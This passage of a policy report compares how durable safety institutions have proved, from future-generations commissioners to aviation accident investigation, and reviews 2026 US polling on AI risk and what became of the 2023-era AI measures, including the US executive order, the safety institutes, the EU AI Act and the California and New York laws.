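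Several countries have gone further and created bodies to speak for people who are not yet born.

| Body | Started | Main power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001 | Could demand time to give an opinion on a bill | No commissioner after 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | 2008 | Could investigate complaints and act to stop environmental damage | Merged into a general ombudsman's office in 2012 |
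| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | 2016 | Public bodies must follow recommendations or publish their reasons | Survived its first decade |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993 | Prepares parliament's reply to a government report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |

The Israeli commissioner's power to demand time mattered because a delay at the end of a parliamentary session can kill a bill. Members of parliament complained that he interfered too much in their work and that his office cost too much. When his five-year term ended, they did not replace him. The party whose leader had sponsored the commission had just lost all its seats.

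Hungary's ombudsman for future generations had about 35 staff and used his powers actively. After the 2010 election, a new government with a two-thirds majority rewrote the constitution and reorganised all the ombudsmen. The office became a deputy post with a much smaller staff, and its holder had to work mostly through the general ombudsman.

The Welsh commissioner can only advise. In 2017 the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, criticised a plan for a new motorway around Newport, and two years later the first minister rejected it because of its cost and environmental impact. Howe's criticism may have helped, but the road would have cost well over £1 billion and might have been rejected anyway. The law behind her office is also hard to enforce. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use it against a school closure, ruling that its duties were too general. Labour, which passed the law, led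 the Welsh government throughout the office's first decade, so the office did not face a hostile majority in that time.

Finland's Committee for the Future has survived many changes of government. Its 17 members all sit in the 200-seat parliament, so abolishing it would take a platform away from politicians in several parties. It seldom handles legislation, and it is hard to name a decision that would have gone differently without it.

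The two survivors could not block anything, and each was part of a routine that required somebody else to respond or report. Modest powers were not enough to ensure survival, because the Office of Technology Assessment could not block anything either. Only 12 of the 535 members of Congress sat on its board, whereas the Finnish body included almost a tenth of parliament. Five bodies are too few to show which of these features explains survival. The Israeli case does suggest that giving someone the power to stop a dangerous decision also gives politicians a reason to remove them.

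### Fixed review dates

A law can require officials to revisit a rule on a fixed schedule, so that updating it doesn't depend on renewed public attention. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits on common air pollutants every five years and revise them if the science requires it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency set a limit for lead in air in 1978 and kept it for 30 years. It started reviews but missed the deadlines until campaigners sued and a court ordered it to finish. In 2008 it cut the limit by 90 percent. The deadlines worked in the end, but only because citizens could enforce them in court, and by then a generation of children had grown up under the old limit.

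Reviews also give a rule's opponents a chance to attack it. The National Taxpayers Union's *reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs* supports a bill under which a bipartisan commission would review federal agencies and recommend which to continue, reorganise or eliminate. The group reasonably argues that many programmes rarely get a proper evaluation. But reviewing whether an agency should exist carries a different risk from reviewing whether a limit is still strict enough, because the agency could be eliminated.

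Expiry clauses, which have already come up in the debate over financial laws, make a measure even more vulnerable when public attention fades. Patashnik advises legislators who have to let something expire to choose benefits whose organised supporters will campaign for renewal, such as dental care for pensioners. Measures with scattered beneficiaries, which include nearly all safety rules, should be permanent or last at least ten years.

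### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger takes effect when an indicator crosses a threshold that legislators set earlier. This avoids the friction that Jones and Baumgartner described, because legislators have already done the bargaining and a small worsening can produce a small response at once.

Switzerland's carbon levy on heating fuels shows how well automatic increases can work. The levy started at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2008 and rose in steps when emissions missed their targets. In 2020, emissions from these fuels were 31 percent below their 1990 level, short of the required 33 percent. The levy therefore rose from 96 to 120 francs in January 2022, seven months after Swiss voters had narrowly rejected a stronger climate law. An increase that needed a new vote that year would probably have failed.

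Under a 1997 American law, Medicare, the health programme for older people, had to cut doctors' fees whenever spending on their services grew faster than a target. Doctors accepted one cut, in 2002, and then lobbied against the rest. Congress overrode the formula 17 times before repealing it in 2015. Each postponement made the next cut larger, and by the end the cut due was 21 percent, which was too large for Congress to accept.

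The Affordable Care Act included a stronger version. If Medicare's costs were rising too fast, an Independent Payment Advisory Board would propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress replaced or blocked them. Spending never grew fast enough to trigger a proposal, no president filled the board's seats, and Congress abolished the board in 2018.

Scheduled increases can fail in the same way. France suspended a planned rise in its carbon tax on fuel in December 2018 after weeks of "yellow vest" protests. *Reactions to policy action* (Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues, 2025) compares that backlash with others in Canada and Mexico, and attributes each to a poor fit between the policy and its social and political setting. The Swiss levy excludes petrol and returns about two-thirds of its revenue to residents and companies. Refunds don't guarantee that a charge will survive, though.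 Canada returned most of the money from its consumer carbon charge to households and still scrapped the charge in 2025.

Triggers thus seem to last when each step is small and the people they burden cannot easily organise. They also need an indicator that moves before the harm occurs and that everyone keeps measuring the same way. Emissions meet this condition fairly well, but tests of AI models do not, because researchers have to replace a test once the best models pass it.

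### Earmarked money

Dedicated funding can protect an agency from the yearly budget decisions that weakened pandemic preparedness. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration to review their products, and these fees now cover about two-thirds of its spending on regulating human drugs. The agency hired more reviewers and made decisions faster. Companies have supported each renewal of the fees because they profit from quick decisions.

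The fund for cleaning up toxic waste sites had no such supporters. Its income came largely from taxes on oil and chemical companies, which gained nothing from paying them. Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995, and by late 2003 the fund was almost empty. General taxpayers then paid most of the government's cleanup costs. Congress brought back the chemical taxes in 2021 and the oil tax in 2022, more than 25 years after they expired.

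Legislators can divert money even more easily when it doesn't come from a dedicated tax. The Affordable Care Act created a public health fund that was supposed to reach $2 billion a year by 2015. A 2012 law held it to $1 billion a year until 2017 and used the savings to help pay for yet another postponement of the cut in doctors' fees. That law overrode both the fund's planned growth and the fee cut, two measures meant to bind later legislators.

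The comparison between drug fees and waste taxes suggests that earmarked funding is safest when the companies that pay also benefit, but those companies have the most to gain from influencing the regulator. The drug fees expire every five years, so the agency has to negotiate its goals with the industry before each renewal.

### Investigating accidents and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

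The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run it because pilots would not trust a body that could punish them. Reporting works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in a flight describes what went wrong.
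2. NASA's staff remove the names, analyse the report and warn the FAA and the industry about hazards.
3. The FAA cannot use the report to punish the person who sent it, except in the case of an accident or a crime. It also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

Use of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has grown over five decades, though most passengers have never heard of it. It received about 400 reports a month at first and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *CALLBACK* reports that the monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000 and that the total has passed 2.3 million.

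More reports don't mean flying has become more dangerous, since traffic has grown and reporting has become easier. ACSF (2026), reviewing a similar scheme for business aviation, concludes that the data show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much it has changed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents separately from the regulators. Congress created it in 1967 and took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974, because an investigation might have to criticise the department's own regulators. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board publishes the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The transportation secretary must reply to each recommendation within 90 days, and *49 USC 1117* (OpenJurist) requires the board to tell Congress every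 year how recipients have responded.

NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts more than 154,000 aviation accident investigations since 1967 and more than 15,700 recommendations across all forms of transport. Recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed. That figure excludes open recommendations, so it does not measure delay. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, however, found that nearly a quarter of 1,396 recommendations to the FAA over about 25 years either ended in a response the board judged unacceptable or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

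The board also takes near disasters seriously. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, causing only eight minor injuries. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the plane with four bolts missing. They blamed the company's training and oversight, cited weak FAA enforcement as a contributing cause, and issued 19 new recommendations.

A year later, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The FAA had this data but had not moved the helicopter route. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent urgent recommendations 37 days after the crash, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately.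 The board's final report added many more recommendations. In July 2026, six months after that report, Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, insisted that all 50 of the investigation's recommendations must be implemented and complained about the remaining gaps.

Even so, this is probably the best record of the five designs. One reason may be that investigators have a steady caseload. The board sent teams to 242 domestic accidents and other events in 2025, most of which got little national coverage, so its staff keep their skills and stay in regular contact with airlines. Bodies focused on the distant future have no such caseload. Aviation also has advantages that are hard to copy, since wreckage and flight recorders survive most crashes, and airlines lose customers if people are afraid to fly.

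### The case against lasting bodies

Most of the bodies described here make elected politicians explain themselves, and a legislature can close them by an ordinary vote or by withholding money, as happened in Israel and the United States. This weakens the criticism that they are undemocratic because a body that can survive a change in public opinion can also survive an election. Triggers and earmarked taxes constrain politicians more, but legislators chose those too and can override them.

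The objection is much stronger against a body with a veto. Defenders of the veto can reply that future people will suffer from irreversible decisions and cannot vote on them. But nobody can check whether a commissioner represents those people accurately. Future people might object as much to a cure delayed by excessive caution as to a danger that an earlier government ignored. That uncertainty is a good reason to require an explanation before an irreversible step, but not to let an unelected official forbid it.

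Industry capture is a more serious worry. For 40 years, the Civil Aeronautics Board let no new airline join the major long-distance carriers, so a durable institution protected established companies at their passengers' expense. Separating the investigator from the regulator helps, but investigators still need technical knowledge that only manufacturers have, so the NTSB lets companies take part in its investigations. In 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information about the Alaska Airlines inquiry after the company discussed unpublished details with reporters.

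Lasting rules can also become outdated. Jordan and Moore, in *Durable by Design?*, find that the most durable and effective policies fix some features and leave others flexible. The ozone treaty, for example, fixes the schedule of expert reviews but lets its members adjust the limits. But opponents can use the same flexibility to loosen a rule quietly, as American bank regulators did with capital requirements.

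American law on appliance efficiency deals with that problem by letting the Energy Department tighten a standard but not weaken it. In 2004 a court used this provision to stop the department from relaxing a rule on air conditioners. A one-way rule suits a field in which engineers understand the product and improvements are fairly predictable. It would be riskier for a new technology, because regulators could not undo early standards that proved too strict, and might set weak ones to avoid that risk.

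## How much attention does the public pay to AI risk?

Legislators have to find time for AI before they can create a standing body to oversee it or schedule regular reviews, and they are more likely to find time if voters raise the subject. In the United States, large majorities tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but hardly anyone mentions it when asked to name the country's biggest problem. It did rise quickly on longer lists of priorities in the second half of 2026.

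### Concern

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it, so the 38 percent who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously. More respondents were worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

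AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research organisation, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Of these, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Three other polls from the same weeks gave similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters want new regulations and think the Trump administration and Congress are not taking the risks seriously enough. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns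 are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 18 to 21 September, found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans consider the risks of AI "very serious".

Pollsters word their questions differently, so the best evidence of change comes from questions that one pollster repeats. The longest useful series is from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38 percent were more concerned than excited. The figure rose to 52 percent by August 2023 and was still 50 percent in mid-2025.

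Gallup found that the share of American workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 15 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2023. The share then slipped slightly before rising seven points in the latest year to 27 percent (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

Other measures moved less in 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in early October, up six points from December 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. The share who think AI is moving too fast also seems to have been stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*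 (2026) put it at 63 percent in February, and YouGov got the same figure in July. These two polls and AP-NORC's offered slightly different answer choices, which could hide a small change but probably not a large one.

### Salience

Gallup asks an open question each month about the country's most important problem. It has no separate category for AI, so it counts those answers under "advancement of computers/technology". Navigator, a progressive polling project, instead shows people a list of issues and asks which five the president and Congress should focus on.

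| Month | Named technology as the top problem (Gallup) | Chose AI among five priorities (Navigator Research) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1% | 7% |
| January to March 2026 | under 0.5% | – |
| April 2026 | 1% | – |
| May to July 2026 | under 0.5% | – |
| August 2026 | 1% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 1% | 16% |
| October 2026 | – | 21% |

The rise in Gallup's figure after the AI incidents of July 2026 is too small to mean much. Gallup's July sample had 1,200 adults, so under 0.5 percent means fewer than six people, and a handful more would have raised the figure to 1 percent. The AI category had also reached 1 percent in December 2025, before those incidents. The category may miss some answers about AI, since Gallup could put an answer like "AI is destroying jobs" under unemployment. But AI would still be a minor issue if the true figure were several times higher. In September, 30 percent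 named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent inflation and 10 percent immigration.

Navigator's figures show a much larger change. The share of people who picked AI from a list of issues tripled to 21 percent, and AI gained more than any other issue Navigator tested in 2026. Seeing AI on a list reminds people of it, so 21 percent overstates how many already had it in mind. But this doesn't explain the increase, because the question was the same each time.

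Part of the rise came before July. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. But Navigator's figure rose four points in the eight months to August and ten in the next two. The July incidents probably contributed to that faster rise, which also coincided with an election campaign and local disputes over data centres. These polls can't separate the causes.

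Both sets of figures can be right. In Wlezien's model, people name only their biggest problem, so an issue can rise from twentieth to sixth in someone's mind without changing their answer to Gallup. Concern about the leading problem was also growing. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that in early October inflation was more important to Americans than at any time in the four years it had been their top issue.

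In the November midterm elections, AI was a second-tier issue at best. Its 21 percent in Navigator's survey was level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and healthcare (41 percent). Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were the leading issues in Gallup's pre-election poll. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

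### Other countries

Concern about AI is lower in many other countries than in the United States. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, but only 16 percent in South Korea. Demand for rules has grown in Britain. In surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 percent in 2022 to 72 percent two years later.

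There is less evidence on salience. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) explains that Gallup put its open question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading answers. The interviews ended before the events of 2026, so we can't tell from them whether AI has since become more prominent outside the United States.

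### What the gap means for politicians

When an issue has high concern but low salience, politicians can delay at little electoral cost. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed this. Suppose a senator blocks such a requirement. The voters who put AI first would otherwise have split evenly between the senator and an opponent who supports the standards, but they now vote on this issue alone. If their views match the public's, then

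cost to the senator's lead = share who put AI first × (share in favour − share opposed)

If 1 percent of voters put AI first, the senator would lose 0.01 × 77, or about 0.8 percentage points. If 5 percent did, the loss would be nearly 4 points, enough to decide a close race. The actual loss could be larger if people who put AI first support safety standards more strongly than everyone else. It would be smaller if both candidates took the same position, or if voters didn't know what the senator had done.

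Voters also have no obvious party to turn to. In Labow's figures, 23 percent trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent trust neither to do a good job. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51 percent of adults said they agreed with neither party's policies on AI. A party could try to win these people over, but so far neither has much support to lose by doing nothing.

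Congressional staff seem to have understood this. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6 percent named AI or data centres, while 93 percent named inflation. State legislators may overestimate how much voters prefer disaster relief to prevention, but these staffers were roughly right about how much AI mattered to voters at the time. If they have not changed their view since, they may now be underestimating how much it matters.

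Broad public support for regulating AI could make a law easier to pass once an event forces Congress to act. Navigator Research found that majorities of Democrats (74 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) wanted more regulation, as did 62 percent of frequent AI users. A politician who supports an AI bill after an incident would therefore have less to fear from most voters than one who supports a carbon tax.

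Popular support is not enough to pass a law, however. Polls in early 2013 showed that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a Senate proposal to expand them failed because its opponents were organised and cared more than its supporters. People who agree on "more regulation" also disagree about what it should be. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent only wanted them to slow down. When Navigator asked people which bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 33 percent chose a new federal agency.

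Party differences could widen too. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast, and YouGov found a 24-point gap on whether its risks are very serious. Americans' concern about climate change depended heavily on what politicians said about it, so today's majorities on AI might not last if one party campaigns for regulation and the other campaigns against it.

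### Where AI stands in the issue-attention cycle

The second half of 2026 looks most like Downs's second stage, alarmed discovery. Navigator's measure of priorities rose steeply within months, after events that made a danger more vivid. But the public lacks the confidence in a quick solution that Downs described. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and most voters think the government isn't taking the risks seriously enough.

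AI's place in Downs's cycle is uncertain. Gallup's open question suggests that most people do not yet see AI as a leading problem, which fits the pre-problem stage. Pew's series suggests that the discovery stage happened in 2023, which would make 2026 one of the revivals that Downs expected after a first cycle. Navigator's steep rise rests on three monthly readings, and nobody can identify a peak until attention has fallen. People also say they would accept slower development for the sake of safety. This might mean they have already faced the sacrifices that end the second stage, but agreeing in a poll does not require them to make any.

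AI may also stay in view longer than the cycle predicts. Downs thought attention fades partly because most people don't suffer from a problem and have few reminders of it. By February 2026, 63 percent of Americans had used AI and 23 percent used it regularly, according to YouGov (2026), and most expected it to reduce the number of jobs. People who fear for their own jobs have a reason to follow AI even when it is no longer new. Data centres give local campaigners something physical to oppose, and EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72 percent of respondents opposed having one in their community. Companies also keep releasing new models for reporters to cover.

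Regular contact with AI could instead make it seem ordinary, just as unusual weather came to seem ordinary when it was repeated in Moore and colleagues' study. Navigator found that frequent users were more often hopeful than anxious about AI (40 percent to 26 percent), while people who rarely or never used it were far more often anxious than hopeful (58 percent to 11 percent). This doesn't prove that use reduces fear, because hopeful people may be more willing to use AI. If use does reduce fear, attention to the risks could fall as use spreads.

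People can also follow news about AI without thinking about its most severe risks. When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick their top two concerns about AI from a list, they most often chose safety and security (44 percent), but that category ranged from scams and cyberattacks to AI threatening humanity. Job losses and data centres could keep AI in the news for years without anyone asking how companies test their most capable models. Legislators could then respond to public anger with money for retraining workers and limits on where companies build data centres, without changing how companies test their models.

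## What remains of the AI measures from the 2023 wave of attention?

Governments have already responded to one surge of attention to AI, and enough time has passed to see how their measures held up. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No leading laboratory paused, but governments later issued an executive order, passed several laws, set up two testing institutes and held a series of summits.

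Public concern hardly fell after 2023, but no comparable surge of alarm came until the incidents of July 2026. Any measure that survived until then did so without a new surge to support it. It is harder to tell whether anything officials have done since would have happened without the July incidents.

### The American executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Among other things, it required developers to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. He could act this fast because the order relied on existing presidential powers.

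President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His replacement order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's. The administration still presents the revocation as an achievement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

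The order lasted less than 15 months, but California and New York later used its threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models their laws cover.

### Two institutes, three new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, so both relied on voluntary agreements. According to a timeline by EA Crux Project, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and published a first joint evaluation with the British institute that November.

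In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but CDO Magazine reported that the center would continue to evaluate models' capabilities and risks. It did so for a while, and the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

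The American center's position then got much worse. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center hired and fired a director within days in April, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. By August Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing its test results. It now has an acting director and another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes how the department has extended the term to emails, speeches and job titles.

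Former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money. The arrangement also makes it harder for the center to publish a finding that embarrasses the president.

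The British institute, created by the Conservatives, also survived a change of government when Labour won the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, leaving out bias and free speech. It kept serious funding, unlike its American counterpart, which gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget.

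In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write the federal AI security center into law with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor called that sum "insufficient".

A wider consortium that advises the American center has changed more openly. It began in 2024 with about 200 industry partners to support safe and trustworthy AI. The National (2026) reports that the consortium has a new name and will now focus on innovation and adoption.

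### Summits and scientific reviews

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and governments launched a network of safety institutes.

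The next host, France, called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and put much more emphasis on investment. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. India called the fourth meeting, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and concentrated on development and access. The summits have continued, but safety, originally their purpose, has become one topic among many. Each host sets the agenda, and the Bletchley Declaration did not require later hosts to keep the focus on safety.

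The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, has kept its original focus on safety. It is a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report has no legal basis and makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps it survive, since a government that dislikes it can ignore it. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second.

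The United Nations took longer to act but gave its work a firmer basis. In October 2023 its secretary-general appointed a temporary advisory body on AI, which recommended a permanent scientific panel. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. It has 40 members and must report every year. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel resembles the expert panels of the ozone treaty, except that there are no limits on AI that countries could tighten in response to its findings.

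### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with the strictest rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The national governments and the Parliament added one, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. Governments had begun to discuss such rules in 2022, before ChatGPT made the gap in the proposal obvious. France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation in November 2023 but gave way the next month.

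The new chapter requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley, a law firm, summarises. The general-purpose rules kept their dates while the high-risk rules slipped:

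| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The older, better-prepared part of the Act was delayed while the late addition kept to its schedule, which is the reverse of what the 1962 drug law might lead us to expect. The preparation had not covered the technical details. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The general-purpose chapter covers far fewer companies, and they could use a code of practice instead.

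The Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. National governments defended it as a way to give companies legal certainty and make Europe more competitive (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. People who want strict rules have reason to worry that one postponement can make the next easier to ask for, as the repeated delays to cuts in American doctors' fees suggest.

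The same amendment also strengthened parts of the Act. It banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. It put the Commission's AI Office, rather than 27 national authorities, in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 companies that received them.

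In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the high-risk rules were more than a year away. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that urges the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The letter also points out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asks for staff who can check them.

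### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss dangerous smaller models and give people false confidence. He then asked a group of experts for advice.

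Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The new law drops the earlier bill's audits and special liability. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Companies had already promised such frameworks voluntarily in Seoul, and the law made them mandatory. It took effect in January 2026.

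New York's RAISE Act also shrank before becoming law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's and signed it that December. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

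The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register and publish a safety framework. All developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California generally allows. Such incidents include death or injury resulting from the theft of a model or a loss of control over one.

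New York's incident reports are exempt from its public records law. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, as it did for pilots who report to NASA. But NASA publishes reports with the names removed. If New York keeps its reports entirely secret, a serious near miss could happen without becoming a focusing event.

New York is still building the office that will receive them. It announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

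Both state laws have faced federal opposition. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws for ten years as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois has nevertheless passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

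### Does legal form explain what lasted?

| Measure | Legal form | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Executive action | Repealed |
| US institute | Executive body with yearly funding | Renamed twice, mission changed |
| UK institute | Executive body with larger funding | Renamed, narrower mission, still strong |
| Summits | Declarations | Renamed, theme changed |
| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned at a summit | Kept |
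| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Strengthened (temporary body made permanent) |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Statute | Kept, enforcement strengthened |
| EU high-risk rules (proposed in 2021) | Statute | Delayed |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | Kept |
| New York's RAISE Act | Statute | Kept, not yet in force |

Legal form seems at first to explain much of why some measures have lasted and others haven't. No statute has been repealed, but the executive order has been revoked and the summits now focus less on safety. Statutes are harder to undo because repealing one takes a legislative majority, whereas a president can revoke an order quickly.

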